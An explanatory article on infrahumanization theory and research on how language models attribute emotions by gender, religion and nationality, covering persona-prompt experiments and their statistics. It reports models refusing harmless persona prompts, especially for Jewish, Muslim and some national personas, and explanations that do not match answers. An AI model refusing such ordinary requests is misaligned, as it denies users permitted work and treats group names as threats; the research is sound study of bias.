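# Uneven emotion attribution to social groups in language models

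## Infrahumanization and how emotion attribution is tested

Infrahumanization is the tendency of people to attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to a group they do not belong to (an out-group) than to their own group (the in-group). People usually do this without being aware of it. The Belgian social psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and several colleagues introduced the idea around 2000. Someone who infrahumanizes the people of a neighboring country readily accepts that they feel fear and pleasure, but is slower to think of them as feeling remorse or nostalgia.

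Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce judgments about what people feel. Since 2024, several research groups have described events to models and asked which emotion a person would feel, or how strongly, while changing the person's gender, religion, nationality or race to see how the answers change. Most of these researchers were looking for stereotypes or gaps in empathy. Whether their results also show infrahumanization depends on what the theory predicts.

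### Primary and secondary emotions

*The emotional side of prejudice* (Leyens, Paladino and colleagues, 2000) starts from the observations that people tend to explain differences between groups by supposing that each group has its own underlying nature, or essence, and that people favor their own group. Leyens and colleagues inferred that people must see their own group's essence as superior. The researchers took "superior" to mean "more human."

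To find out what people regard as distinctively human, researchers asked students in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium, and in Tenerife, one of Spain's Canary Islands, to list and rank the features that define human nature. Intelligence, feelings and language ranked highest in both places, according to *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation* (Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues, 2004), a review of the research program. The team chose to study feelings because other psychologists had already shown that people discriminate on the basis of intelligence and language. Participants also have less reason to guard their answers about emotions, because few people think of emotions as a matter of equality.

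The students used the French word *sentiment* or the Spanish *sentimiento*, which cover only feelings that humans have. French has a second word, *émotion*, for feelings that people think animals share. English has no such pair, but Demoulin, Leyens and colleagues (2004) found in *Dimensions of "uniquely" and "non-uniquely" human emotions* that English speakers make much the same distinction. Participants in Belgium, Spain and the United States rated how uniquely human each of a series of emotion words was, and the ratings agreed closely across four languages.

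Primary emotions are those that people believe humans share with other animals, such as surprise, anger, pain, pleasure and fear. Secondary emotions are those that people believe only humans have, such as tenderness, love, hope, guilt and shame. Study participants saw secondary emotions as less intense, less visible to others, appearing later in life, and more closely tied to morality and thought. The distinction is a matter of degree and reflects people's beliefs about animals, which may differ from what animals actually feel.

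The theory makes three claims:

- People attribute fewer secondary emotions to out-groups than to their in-group.
- They attribute primary emotions equally to both, since everyone has those, including animals.
- The gap in secondary emotions appears for positive and negative emotions alike.

According to the theory, people attribute both hope and guilt to their own group. This third claim is the surprising one, because people who simply like their own group better should attribute hope to it and guilt to others.

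### The first experiments

The founding experiments compared students from the Canary Islands with students from mainland Spain. The two populations have a history of mild conflict, and the mainlanders have higher status. In the first of three studies in *Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions* (Leyens, Vaes and colleagues, 2001), members of both groups attributed more positive secondary emotions to their own group than to the other. The same held for negative secondary emotions in the second study. In the third, which used no emotion words, participants estimated the averages of two sets of numbers that supposedly represented characteristics of the two groups. Their estimates again showed a reluctance to attribute secondary emotions to the out-group.

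The basic method is simple. In the second study, participants received a list of 26 words that mixed positive and negative primary and secondary emotions with "intelligence," "talent" and some filler traits. Half of them picked about 12 words that were typical of their own group, and the other half did so for the other group. Both islanders and mainlanders chose more secondary emotions for their own group and assigned primary emotions evenly to both groups. Mainlanders also rated themselves as much more intelligent than the islanders. The islanders, who had lower status, rated the two groups as equally intelligent but still attributed more secondary emotions to their own.

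Other experiments tested for the same bias less directly. *Differential Association of Uniquely and Non Uniquely Human Emotions* (Paladino, Leyens and colleagues, 2002) used a reaction-time test in which participants sort names and emotion words with two keys. In one round, Belgian names shared a key with secondary emotions, and North African names shared the other key with primary emotions. Another round reversed the pairing. Belgian participants took 826 milliseconds on average with the first pairing and 883 with the second. Spanish participants, who saw only negative emotions such as remorse and terror, showed a similar gap (759 against 800). However, the method cannot show whether the gap comes from linking the in-group with secondary emotions or from linking the out-group with primary ones.

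One alternative explanation is familiarity. Secondary emotions are hard to see from outside, so people may notice them more often in those they know well. If so, people should attribute the most secondary emotions to themselves, fewer to their own group and fewest to the out-group. Demoulin and colleagues review a test of this with Canary Islanders, who attributed the most to their own group, fewer to themselves and fewest to mainlanders. They concluded that familiarity is probably not the main explanation, though they did not rule out some effect.

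The bias also varies. According to Leyens, Vaes and colleagues (2003), in *Emotional prejudice, essentialism, and nationalism*, it disappears when the out-group member is presented as enough of an individual, for example with a full name. Rodriguez Perez, Delgado Rodriguez and colleagues (2011) found that people attribute more secondary emotions to out-groups that they know well, have friends in or see as similar to themselves. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, list similar findings for many pairs of groups, but psychologists still dispute whether the method measures how human a group seems or only how likeable it seems.

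### Telling infrahumanization from favoritism

Suppose participants rate how typical each emotion is of a group, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The invented ratings below show how the two patterns differ.

| Emotion | Kind | Infrahumanization: own group | Infrahumanization: other group | Favoritism: own group | Favoritism: other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Secondary, positive | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
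| Guilt | Secondary, negative | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Pleasure | Primary, positive | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Fear | Primary, negative | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings for hope are identical in both patterns, so measuring only hope would not distinguish them. Guilt distinguishes them best, because a participant who infrahumanizes the other group attributes less guilt to it, while one who merely favors the in-group attributes more guilt to the other group. Primary emotions also help, because favoritism affects their ratings and infrahumanization does not.

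If participants attributed less feeling of every kind to the other group, and so gave it lower ratings for all four emotions, the results would fit neither pattern. The low rating for fear would count against favoritism, and the low ratings for both primary emotions would count against infrahumanization.

### Related ideas about seeing people as less than human

Infrahumanization is related to dehumanization but milder. Dehumanization ranges from subtle denials of human qualities to open comparison with animals. Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguishes two forms. In the animalistic form, people deny others the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as refinement and self-control. In the mechanistic form, they deny others qualities basic to human nature, such as warmth and emotion, and so liken them to objects or machines. Infrahumanization is close to the animalistic form,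 while lower ratings for every emotion, as in the last example, look more like the mechanistic form.

The same group can be rated differently on human nature and uniquely human traits. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people below their own group on the first but above it on the second.

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, proposed that people judge minds on experience, the capacity to feel, and agency, the capacity to plan and act. According to Harvard University's account of the study, *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), respondents rated normal adults highest on both and saw God as having agency but little experience. Experience includes emotions from both of Leyens's categories, primary and secondary. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* lists fear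 and rage under it, along with pride and embarrassment. People could therefore rate a group high on experience while still denying it secondary emotions.

Kteily and colleagues also measured open dehumanization. They showed participants the "Ascent of Man" picture, five silhouettes that run from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human, and asked them to place the average member of each group along it with a slider scored from 0 to 100. In the first study, which analyzed answers from 172 Americans, participants placed Europeans about level with Americans, but Arabs 10.6 points lower and Muslims 14.0 points lower. Participants can easily see what this scale measures, but probably cannot when they tick "guilt" or "fear" on a word list, so the two methods can give different results for the same group.

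### How researchers put the question to a language model

A language model predicts the next word in a text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web, and from this it learns grammar, facts, and which words tend to appear together. If writers describe women as sad more often than they describe men that way, the model will tend to treat "sad" as more likely in a passage about a woman than in one about a man.

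Developers then post-train the model, aiming to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Post-training can weaken an association from the training text, leave it unchanged or add a new one. The chatbots that people use have been through both stages, so a biased answer alone is not enough to tell which stage caused the bias.

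These experiments usually use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a member of some group. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in response to an event, a task called emotion attribution. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) did the same with nationalities in *From Anger to Joy*. In one example, Google's Gemma 2 had to name the emotion it would feel after a big fight with its parents. It answered "anger" as a person from the United States and "sadness" as a person from Zambia.

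Only the country changed between the two prompts, so it must account for the different answers. But one pair of answers is weak evidence, because small changes in wording can also alter a model's answers. Both teams therefore used thousands of events and three versions of the persona instruction.

Their events came from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR). According to the University of Geneva's page *Research Material*, psychologists collected the data during the 1990s, mostly to study how people appraise and react to emotional situations. Nearly 3,000 students in 37 countries described a time when they had felt each of seven emotions: joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. Some descriptions are full sentences, and others are as short as "Getting into a crowded bus."

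The version that language researchers use has 7,665 events, or about 1,095 per emotion. Seven reports from each of 3,000 students would total 21,000, so this version seems to contain only part of the survey. That may be why Kamruzzaman and colleagues count 16 countries in it instead of 37.

The events in ISEAR are real, and each comes with the emotion that the person reported, so researchers can compare a model's answer with a human one. ISEAR is less suited to testing infrahumanization, because its seven emotions include two typical negative secondary emotions, guilt and shame, but no positive ones such as hope or love. An experiment that limits models to these seven answers cannot test the claim that the bias covers both positive and negative emotions. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting the model answer with any emotion word.

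### Three places to put the group label

Every emotion judgment involves an experiencer, who has the emotion, and a perceiver, who judges what it is or how strong it is. Researchers can attach a group label to either role or to both. The later sections rely on this distinction because the same difference in a model's answers means different things depending on which roles are labeled.

Plaza-del-Arco et al. and Kamruzzaman et al. put the group label on the person who has the emotion. Their prompts tell the model to be, for example, a woman or a Zambian and ask what "you" would feel, so the label describes the experiencer rather than the perceiver. This design shows which emotions a model attributes to different groups, but it doesn't specify who is judging, so there is no in-group or out-group.

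Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, gave a model a description of an emotional scene, followed by a phrase such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is." They then looked at which emotion word the model predicted next. The group label applies to the person interpreting the scene, and the person in the scene has no stated group. The answers therefore show how the model predicts members of a group will read emotions, but they don't directly measure which emotions it attributes to that group.

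In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) assigned a group to both the model and the person whose emotion it rated. For example, they told the model, "You are a white person," and then showed it an event that had happened to a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic person. The model rated the strength of that person's emotion from 0 to 100. The researchers could then compare ratings for pairs from the same group with ratings for pairs from different groups.

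Only this last design has both an in-group and an out-group, which the definition of infrahumanization requires. A language model has no nationality or religion of its own, so the prompt has to supply one. Hou and colleagues' experiment still has an important difference from the Canary Islands studies, in which Leyens and colleagues asked which emotions people attribute to a group. Hou and colleagues told the model which emotion the person felt and asked only how strong it was.

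## Gender and religion: the first persona experiments

Several later studies of emotion attribution take their method from a gender experiment that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues presented in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They collected the answers in January and February 2024 from models released in 2023, so the counts below describe systems that are several generations old. Later experiments have supported some of the findings and cast doubt on how widely others apply.

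### How the gender experiment worked

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave five models the same 7,586 events from ISEAR, after removing invalid entries such as "NO RESPONSE." The models were the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.

One event reads "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." The first part of its prompt begins "Take the role of a woman" and tells the model to stay true to the characteristics of that role. The second part gives the event and asks for the main emotion that "you" would feel. It asks the model to name only one emotion, without explanation. The researchers sent the same prompt with "man" in place of "woman," and repeated the pair with two other persona instructions, which begin "You are" and "Adopt the identity of."

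This makes six prompts per event for each model and 227,580 answers in total, half for each gender. The researchers set the models to pick the most probable word at every step, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. They told the models to name one emotion, but some answers were sentences, emojis or refusals. The team dropped every answer longer than one word and merged forms such as "angry" and "anger," which left 212,936 answers containing 471 different words.

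### Anger for men, sadness for women

The table shows how often the five models together gave eight of the most common answers.

| Emotion | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Regret | 3,631 | 2,611 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Disappointment | 5,567 | 6,441 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

Models attributed anger to men almost twice as often as to women, and sadness to women about one and a half times as often as to men. The relative gap for pride is even wider, while the gaps for fear and disappointment are much smaller, below 20%. The models answered "anger" to 11.6% of the prompts about men and 6.2% of those about women, so most of the time they chose something else for both.

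The researchers also compared the emotions that models attributed to men and women for the same event. Among events that drew anger for a man, 53% also drew anger for a woman. The rest mostly drew sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal instead. Events that drew sadness for a woman often drew anger, disappointment or frustration for a man. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues read this as a difference in agency. An angry person feels entitled to better treatment and wants to act, while a sad person feels helpless. Some of the rarer words fit that reading. Only men received "bravado," "authority" and "stoicism," and only women received "hysteria," "helpless" and "nurturing."

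The size of the gaps varied widely between models. Each figure in the next table, calculated from the published counts, is the number of times a model attributed the emotion to men divided by the number for women. A figure above 1 means the model attributed the emotion to men more often.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
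| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 5.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The largest Llama 2 model had by far the widest gap for anger, with 3,270 answers for men and 645 for women. Within the Llama 2 family, the gap grew with model size. Mistral-7B had the smallest differences overall, followed by GPT-4, which had only a slight gap for sadness.

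The direction of the gender differences is the same in every model for the eight emotions in the first table, but not for guilt and shame, although Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues write that it never changes. The smallest Llama 2 model attributed shame more often to women, while the two larger Llama 2 models attributed it more often to men. Neither gender consistently received less of these two secondary emotions. Across all five models, the totals for guilt are 5,967 for men and 6,420 for women, and those for shame are 5,053 for men and 4,933 for women.

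### Reasons the models gave

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked for a short explanation along with the emotion. For the serious argument, the smallest Llama 2 model attributed anger to the man, citing a "natural instinct" to defend himself, and sadness to the woman, citing distance and loss in the relationship.

Sometimes the emotion was the same and only the reasoning differed. GPT-4 chose surprise for both a woman and a man who realized they had thought only of themselves. It cited society's expectation that women be nurturing in explaining the woman's surprise, and values that many people try to uphold in explaining the man's. Counting only emotion words would miss this difference.

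In a third pattern, models refused to answer for one gender, usually the woman. Given the event "When I was insulted by a man," the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in the woman's role first responded that it was a machine and could not feel emotions, then answered "hurt." In the man's role, it answered "anger" without the disclaimer.

These explanations are useful examples of gendered language but weaker evidence of why a model picked an emotion. A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation may not match what led to the answer.

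### Stereotype or lived experience

If men really do feel anger in situations that sadden women, a model that attributes anger to men and sadness to women is describing people correctly, not stereotyping them. ISEAR can be used to check this because it also records each respondent's gender. For example, the respondent who described the serious argument was a woman, and she reported anger.

To run the check on all the events, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues changed the prompt so that the model had to choose one of the seven ISEAR emotions. They then compared its answers with the reported emotions using two standard measures, recall and precision. For anger, recall is the share of events people reported as anger that the model also labeled anger, and precision is the share of the model's anger answers that match the reports. A model that answered anger to everything would have perfect recall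 but very poor precision.

They published the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how many times the model answered with each emotion for every 100 events that people had reported with that emotion. An evenly balanced model would score close to 100.

| Emotion | Persona | Precision | Recall | Answers per 100 reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
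| Anger | Man | 0.51 | 0.93 | 182 |
| Anger | Woman | 0.81 | 0.49 | 60 |
| Sadness | Man | 0.85 | 0.88 | 104 |
| Sadness | Woman | 0.46 | 0.98 | 213 |

In a man's role, the model answered "anger" for nearly all the events where people had reported anger, but also for many where they had reported something else. Its number of sadness answers was about right. In a woman's role, it gave too few anger answers, missing half the events where people had reported anger, and more than twice as many sadness answers as it should have.

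The researchers conclude from this that the attributions follow stereotypes and do not reflect lived experience. The first half of that conclusion has good support, because the errors lean toward well-documented beliefs that women are emotional and men are angry.

ISEAR respondents described one event per emotion, so men and women contributed anger and sadness in roughly equal proportions regardless of how often they felt each in daily life. The data therefore cannot show whether men get angry more often than women. A model that had correctly learned such a difference, and used it when an event was ambiguous, would still lose points on this test. Each event also comes from a single person, so nobody knows what someone of another gender would have felt in the same situation.

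The researchers present results only for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because, they write, all five models show the same patterns. But it was among the more skewed of the five, and Mistral-7B and GPT-4 would probably have come out closer to the reports.

### Later experiments on gender

Sadhu and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, and also found that models attribute different emotions to men and women. The pattern is therefore not limited to English, although gender roles in Bangla-speaking societies may shape it differently.

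*AI Will Always Love You* (2025) also found a link between men and anger when it tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families as romantic companions. When the researchers restricted the models' choice of emotions, companions with a male persona chose anger more often than those with a female or gender-neutral one. In scenarios involving abuse, the female and neutral companions used anger about as often as a model with no persona, while the male ones used it significantly more. The male persona therefore seems to have increased the use of anger, at least in those scenarios.

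Kamruzzaman and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about nationality, found the same split when they added a gender to each country. Models attributed more anger and disgust to men and more sadness and fear to women. However, they attributed joy about equally to both, whereas models in the 2024 experiment attributed it mostly to women.

These experiments all asked the model to play the person feeling the emotion. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (early 2026), Herbert, Sun and colleagues asked models to judge someone else's emotions instead. They started from 1,000 software-written photo captions, each describing a person, what the person was doing and where. They made three versions of each caption, with a man, a woman and a person of unstated gender. From a list of 26 emotions, the models then picked every one the person was likely to feel.

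The gender differences nearly disappeared. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek's chat model and the very small TinyLlama showed no significant difference between men and women for any emotion. GPT-4o mini showed one (doubt or confusion), Mistral-7B one (pleasure) and Llama 3.3 two (anticipation and sensitivity). None of the six models showed a significant gender difference for anger, sadness or fear.

Herbert and colleagues nonetheless conclude that most of the models show significant gender bias for at least one emotion, which overstates their evidence. Only half of the models, three of six, showed such a bias, and only four of the paper's 155 comparisons were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight.

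The change could be due to the newer models, the different task, or both. Mistral-7B offers the best evidence, since both teams tested it, though in different versions. In 2024 it attributed anger to men about 19% more often than to women, while in the caption experiment it showed no detectable gap. Models may stereotype less when judging another person than when role-playing, and an instruction to stay true to the characteristics of "a man" may encourage them to exaggerate. But the caption experiment was also far smaller, with 1,000 captions per gender against more than 22,000 prompts. It could easily have missed a 19% difference in an emotion the model rarely chose, though it would be less likely to miss a gap as wide as the largest Llama 2 model's.

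The team also tried to remove what bias there was in Mistral-7B. Telling it to disregard any gender bias did not help. Showing it two example captions that differed only in gender made the bias worse, producing significant differences for five emotions, including happiness and fatigue. Further training on 100 captions, each in three gender versions with identical answers, removed every detectable difference. But the retrained model never answered anger, and it gave about 21 of the 26 emotions for each caption, compared with three before, which left little room for its answers to differ by gender.

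### Gender differences without a gender label

Models can also treat men's and women's emotions differently when nobody mentions gender. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested trained classifiers, word-list methods and language models on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social media platform where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The writers' own tags served as the correct answers. None of the methods was given information about who wrote each post.

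The researchers counted how often a tool mistook a negative mood for a positive one, or the reverse, and how often it read an emotional post as neutral. Both errors were more common for posts by men, across all types of tools. In the preregistered comparisons, the error rate was never significantly higher for women's posts. The preregistration did not cover the language models, but each one the team tested made more errors on men's posts. Privacy rules kept the researchers from sending posts to outside companies, so they could not test the largest commercial models.

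The gaps were widest for excited, furious and lonely, and small for annoyed, frustrated and angry. Such gaps can distort research. For 48% of the combinations of tool and mood, a group of women would appear at least 10% more likely to express the mood than a group of men, even if both groups expressed it equally often.

Human annotators also misread men's emotions more often than women's. Smirnov and colleagues used a newer English collection modeled on ISEAR, in which annotators guessed the emotion in 1,001 event descriptions without knowing the writer's gender. The annotators were wrong 27.8% of the time for descriptions by men and 23.6% of the time for those by women. Men may express their feelings less explicitly, which would make them harder for anyone to read. Or annotators may have learned to recognize the way women write about emotion, and models trained on their labels would then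 inherit the problem. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The persona experiments gave the man and the woman exactly the same event, so writing style cannot explain the gaps. They show that naming a man in the prompt can make a model attribute more anger. Separately, research on people's own descriptions of their feelings has found that models have more trouble recognizing men's emotions, even when all mention of gender is removed.

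### The companion study on religion

*Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry et al., 2024) applied the same method to religion a few months after the gender experiment. Differences between religions are harder to interpret than differences between genders, because religious traditions teach their followers which emotions to cultivate and which to restrain. A model that attributes different emotions to a Buddhist and a Catholic might be repeating a stereotype or reflecting those teachings.

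The team used the same 7,586 events and the same three persona instructions. The personas represented Jews, Catholics, Protestants, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus at three levels of observance. A "devout" persona is firmly committed to the faith, a "practicing" one regularly observes its traditions, and a "cultural" one identifies with the heritage without practicing. Adding a non-religious persona made 19 personas in total. The experiment covered seven models: the three sizes of Llama 2, two newer Llama 3 models, a later version of Mistral-7B, and GPT-4o. Each model received 57 prompts per event, which produced just over three million answers in total. As before, the models could reply with any emotion word.

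### Which religions the models refused to play

Some models often declined to answer, at rates that varied by religion. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 55.6% of the prompts with a Jewish persona and 31.8% of those with a Muslim one. Refusal rates for Protestants, Hindus and Catholics were between 6% and 9%. The models seldom refused to play a Buddhist and almost never refused to play a non-religious person.

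Only some models had the problem. The largest Llama 2 rarely refused for any group. The smaller Llama 3 refused 7% to 8% of the time for Jews and Muslims. The larger Llama 3 and Mistral-7B almost never refused, and GPT-4o never did.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe Judaism and Islam as stigmatized in these models. They suggest that this stems from current conflicts and from existing research on religion and language technology, which deals largely with antisemitism and Islamophobia. A model would then learn to connect the words "Jew" and "Muslim" with toxic content and refuse prompts that contain them. Refusing to say what a Jewish person would feel when a grandmother dies protects no one and treats the group's name as a warning sign. But a refusal differs from a hostile portrayal, and it may well come from post-training meant to prevent one. Refusals also leave less data to analyze.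 More than half of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's answers for Jews are missing, so its emotion counts for them are based only on the events it answered.

### Varied and stereotyped portrayals

When the models did answer, they attributed a more varied set of emotions to followers of the religions most common in the United States and Europe than to Hindus and Buddhists, who were given a few stock ones.

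Every model tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, however observant they were. The smallest Llama 2 gave that answer for 12,628 of the 22,758 prompts about cultural Buddhists, or 55%, although the events included insults, exam results and crowded buses as well as occasions for sympathy. For Hindus, the same model often gave answers that are not emotions. It replied *dharma*, the principles of a moral life, or *ahimsa*, the principle of nonviolence, to about 65% of the prompts about devout Hindus.

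Other groups had their own fixed associations. The smallest Llama 2 attributed shame to devout Jews 9,579 times, and to each of the other five devout groups between 2,100 and 2,900 times. The smaller Llama 3 often answered *kvetch* for Jews, a word of Yiddish origin for complaining about trivial things. For Muslims, its most common answer was *khushu*, a state of humility before God. For non-religious people in the same events, it gave ordinary emotions such as frustration and sadness.

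The pattern also applied to Christians to some extent. The smallest Llama 2 attributed sorrow to cultural Catholics in about a third of its answers, more than three times as often as to cultural Protestants. The researchers connect this with Catholicism's emphasis on confession and the suffering of Christ. The difference in how the models treat Western and Eastern religions is therefore one of degree, and it is clearest in the Llama models.

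GPT-4o, by contrast, gave no specifically religious emotions apart from gratitude, and its answers varied little between religions, except for Buddhists. Mistral-7B gave similar answers for Jews, Christians and Muslims, with disappointment and regret the most common. The models generally portrayed non-religious people as frustrated, disappointed and regretful.

### Stereotype or educated guess

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes are hard to separate from what a religion teaches. Compassion is central to Buddhism, for example, so a devout Buddhist may well try to respond to an insult with compassion. The models also attributed religious emotions more often to more observant personas, as one would expect if they had learned something about religious practice.

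Two findings count against the charitable reading. Buddhism values compassion alongside love, joy and equanimity, but the models rarely chose the other three, even for events that suited them better. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was an exception, answering with equanimity more than 4,000 times at each level of observance. The models also gave conflicting answers about Hindus. Llama 2 favored *ahimsa*, while Llama 3 favored *krodha*, or wrath, which Hindu teaching discourages. If both families had drawn on sound knowledge of Hinduism, they would probably not have given opposite answers. Each seems instead to have associated a few Sanskrit words with the label "Hindu" and used them regardless of the event.

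The religion study did not compare the models' answers with what Buddhists, Muslims or Catholics had reported in ISEAR, although the survey records respondents' religion. A comparison of this kind made the gender experiment more persuasive. Here it would have had its own difficulties, since the survey asked only for events tied to seven set emotions, which did not include compassion. Without the comparison, the case for stereotyping rests on how narrow and inconsistent the models' answers are.

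The groups with the most stereotyped portrayals received a narrower range of emotions, but sometimes more of the secondary emotions, which people regard as distinctively human. Shame is a secondary emotion, and compassion is at least closer to that category than to fear or pleasure. A portrayal of a Buddhist who feels compassion on a crowded bus, at a funeral and after an insult is a caricature, but it does not liken the Buddhist to an animal.

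Later work on religion has mostly studied other questions. Hou and colleagues included religious groups in their experiment on the intensity of emotions. In May 2026, researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities collected data on much newer systems, including GPT 5.5 and Claude 4.7. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), they surveyed 1,125 American adults on when they expect religion to appear in an answer and gave 27 models 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction. The researchers argue that a model should recognize when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A model could do this well and still stereotype the emotions of religious groups, for example by answering "compassion" whenever someone asks it to respond as a Buddhist.

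## Nationality: which emotions models give to people from different countries

Two studies have extended the ISEAR experiments to nationality. Kamruzzaman and colleagues studied which emotions models attribute to people from 110 countries. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) compared models' answers with the emotions that people in 15 countries had reported, to test whether accuracy depends more on the persona's country or on the country an event came from.

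Both studies face the same difficulty as the religion experiment, that of telling a stereotype from real knowledge of a culture.

### Emotions by region

Kamruzzaman and colleagues took 22 countries from each of the United Nations' five regional groups. These groups are based more on diplomacy than on culture. The Asia-Pacific group includes Japan, Saudi Arabia, Cyprus and Tuvalu, and the Western European group also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

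The team tested Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Pairing 7,665 events with 110 countries gave 843,150 combinations, or about ten million prompts across three persona instructions and four models. The models could answer with any emotion word.

Overall, the models attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific group, and fear, joy and disappointment more often to Africans. They attributed embarrassment and regret more often to Western Europeans, and frustration and disgust more often to Eastern Europeans. Shame, embarrassment and regret are secondary emotions and fear is a primary one, so the pattern is relevant to infrahumanization, discussed in a later section.

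The next table lists the emotions that the researchers single out for each model. A dash means that they mention none for that region.

| Model | Asia-Pacific | Africa | Eastern Europe | Latin America | Western Europe and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Shame, sadness | Fear, joy, disappointment | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | Shame, sadness | Fear, joy | – | – | Embarrassment, guilt, anxiety |
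| Llama 3.2 | – | Fear, disappointment | – | Frustration | Embarrassment |
| Mistral-7B | – | Fear, disappointment | Pride, frustration | Sorrow | – |

Only the link between Africans and fear appears in all four models. The link between Asia-Pacific countries and shame, which the researchers emphasize most, appears in two. Even in Gemma 2, the difference in shame between Asia-Pacific and African personas was not statistically significant, so that model associated shame with both regions.

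Nearly all the other differences were statistically significant. The researchers compared every pair of regions on each model's ten most common emotions, and only 20 of the 400 comparisons fell short of significance. But each model answered about 506,000 prompts per region, so even a gap between 5.0% and 5.1% would count as significant. The researchers give no standard measure of how large the regional differences are, so their results are good evidence that the models treat regions differently but much weaker evidence that the differences are large enough to notice.

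### Adding gender to nationality

A further test gave the personas both a gender and a nationality and had the models choose one of the seven ISEAR emotions. The same gender pattern as before appeared alongside the regional one, with Asia-Pacific personas again receiving more shame. Men also received more shame than women. The results for disgust were less consistent. The researchers describe disgust as an emotion that models link with men, but women received more of it in Latin America and Asia-Pacific, the two regions for which they published a test.

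The statistics for this part are hard to interpret. The researchers list nine comparisons with chi-squared values between 0.013 and 0.376, and report seven as significant. A chi-squared value for this kind of comparison must exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so either the column is mislabeled or the numbers are wrong.

The team also measured whether adding gender brought the models closer to the emotions people had reported. Accuracy rose on anger for male personas and on fear for female personas, but mostly fell on joy and guilt. In the published figures, the gain on fear for female personas is exactly 0.05 in all 16 countries, and the gain on anger for male personas is exactly 0.05 in 15 of them. Separate measurements rarely agree so closely, so these figures need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

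### How the models explained their answers

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also collected about 2,000 answers with explanations from personas representing four countries in each region. One event was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. Llama 3.2's answer for the Chinese persona was shame, with an explanation that cited Confucian values of family unity. For the Indian persona, the answer was frustration, and the explanation was that cultural and family expectations make such arguments common. For the American persona, the answer was anxiety because the argument might escalate and damage the relationship, with no mention of the United States or American culture.

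The same contrast appeared when the researchers used software to group the explanations by topic. The largest topics for China included words such as "harmony," "respect" and "culture," and those for Russia and Cuba included "Russian" and "Cuban." The ten largest topics for the United States were about embarrassment in public, the loss of a friend, or arguments, and none included "American" or "culture." The models explained an American's emotions by the situation but treated people from most of the other countries as representatives of their culture.

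Sometimes the cultural reason a model gave did not explain its answer. When someone took the persona's belongings without asking, Mistral-7B gave sadness for a Brazilian, anger for a Cuban and disappointment for a Ghanaian. Each time, its explanation was that the person's culture values respect for others or their property. If the cultures share that value, it cannot explain why the emotions differ. The model seems to have produced an emotion and added a cultural justification that would have suited any country.

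Other explanations relied on harsher assumptions. Mistral-7B attributed fear to a North Korean who had missed lectures, because of possible punishment, but only regret to an American. For a person whose employer made a sexual advance at work, Gemma 2 attributed anger if the person was Slovenian and shame if the person was Chinese, citing worry about bringing dishonor to the family. As with the gender experiment, these explanations may not reveal how a model reached its answer, but they show which ideas about a country it connects with an emotion.

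### Refusals by country

Three of the four models almost never refused to answer. Llama 3.2 refused about 4% of prompts overall, but the rate varied widely by country.

| Persona's country | Refused by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 27.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 14.8% |
| Iraq | 9.4% |
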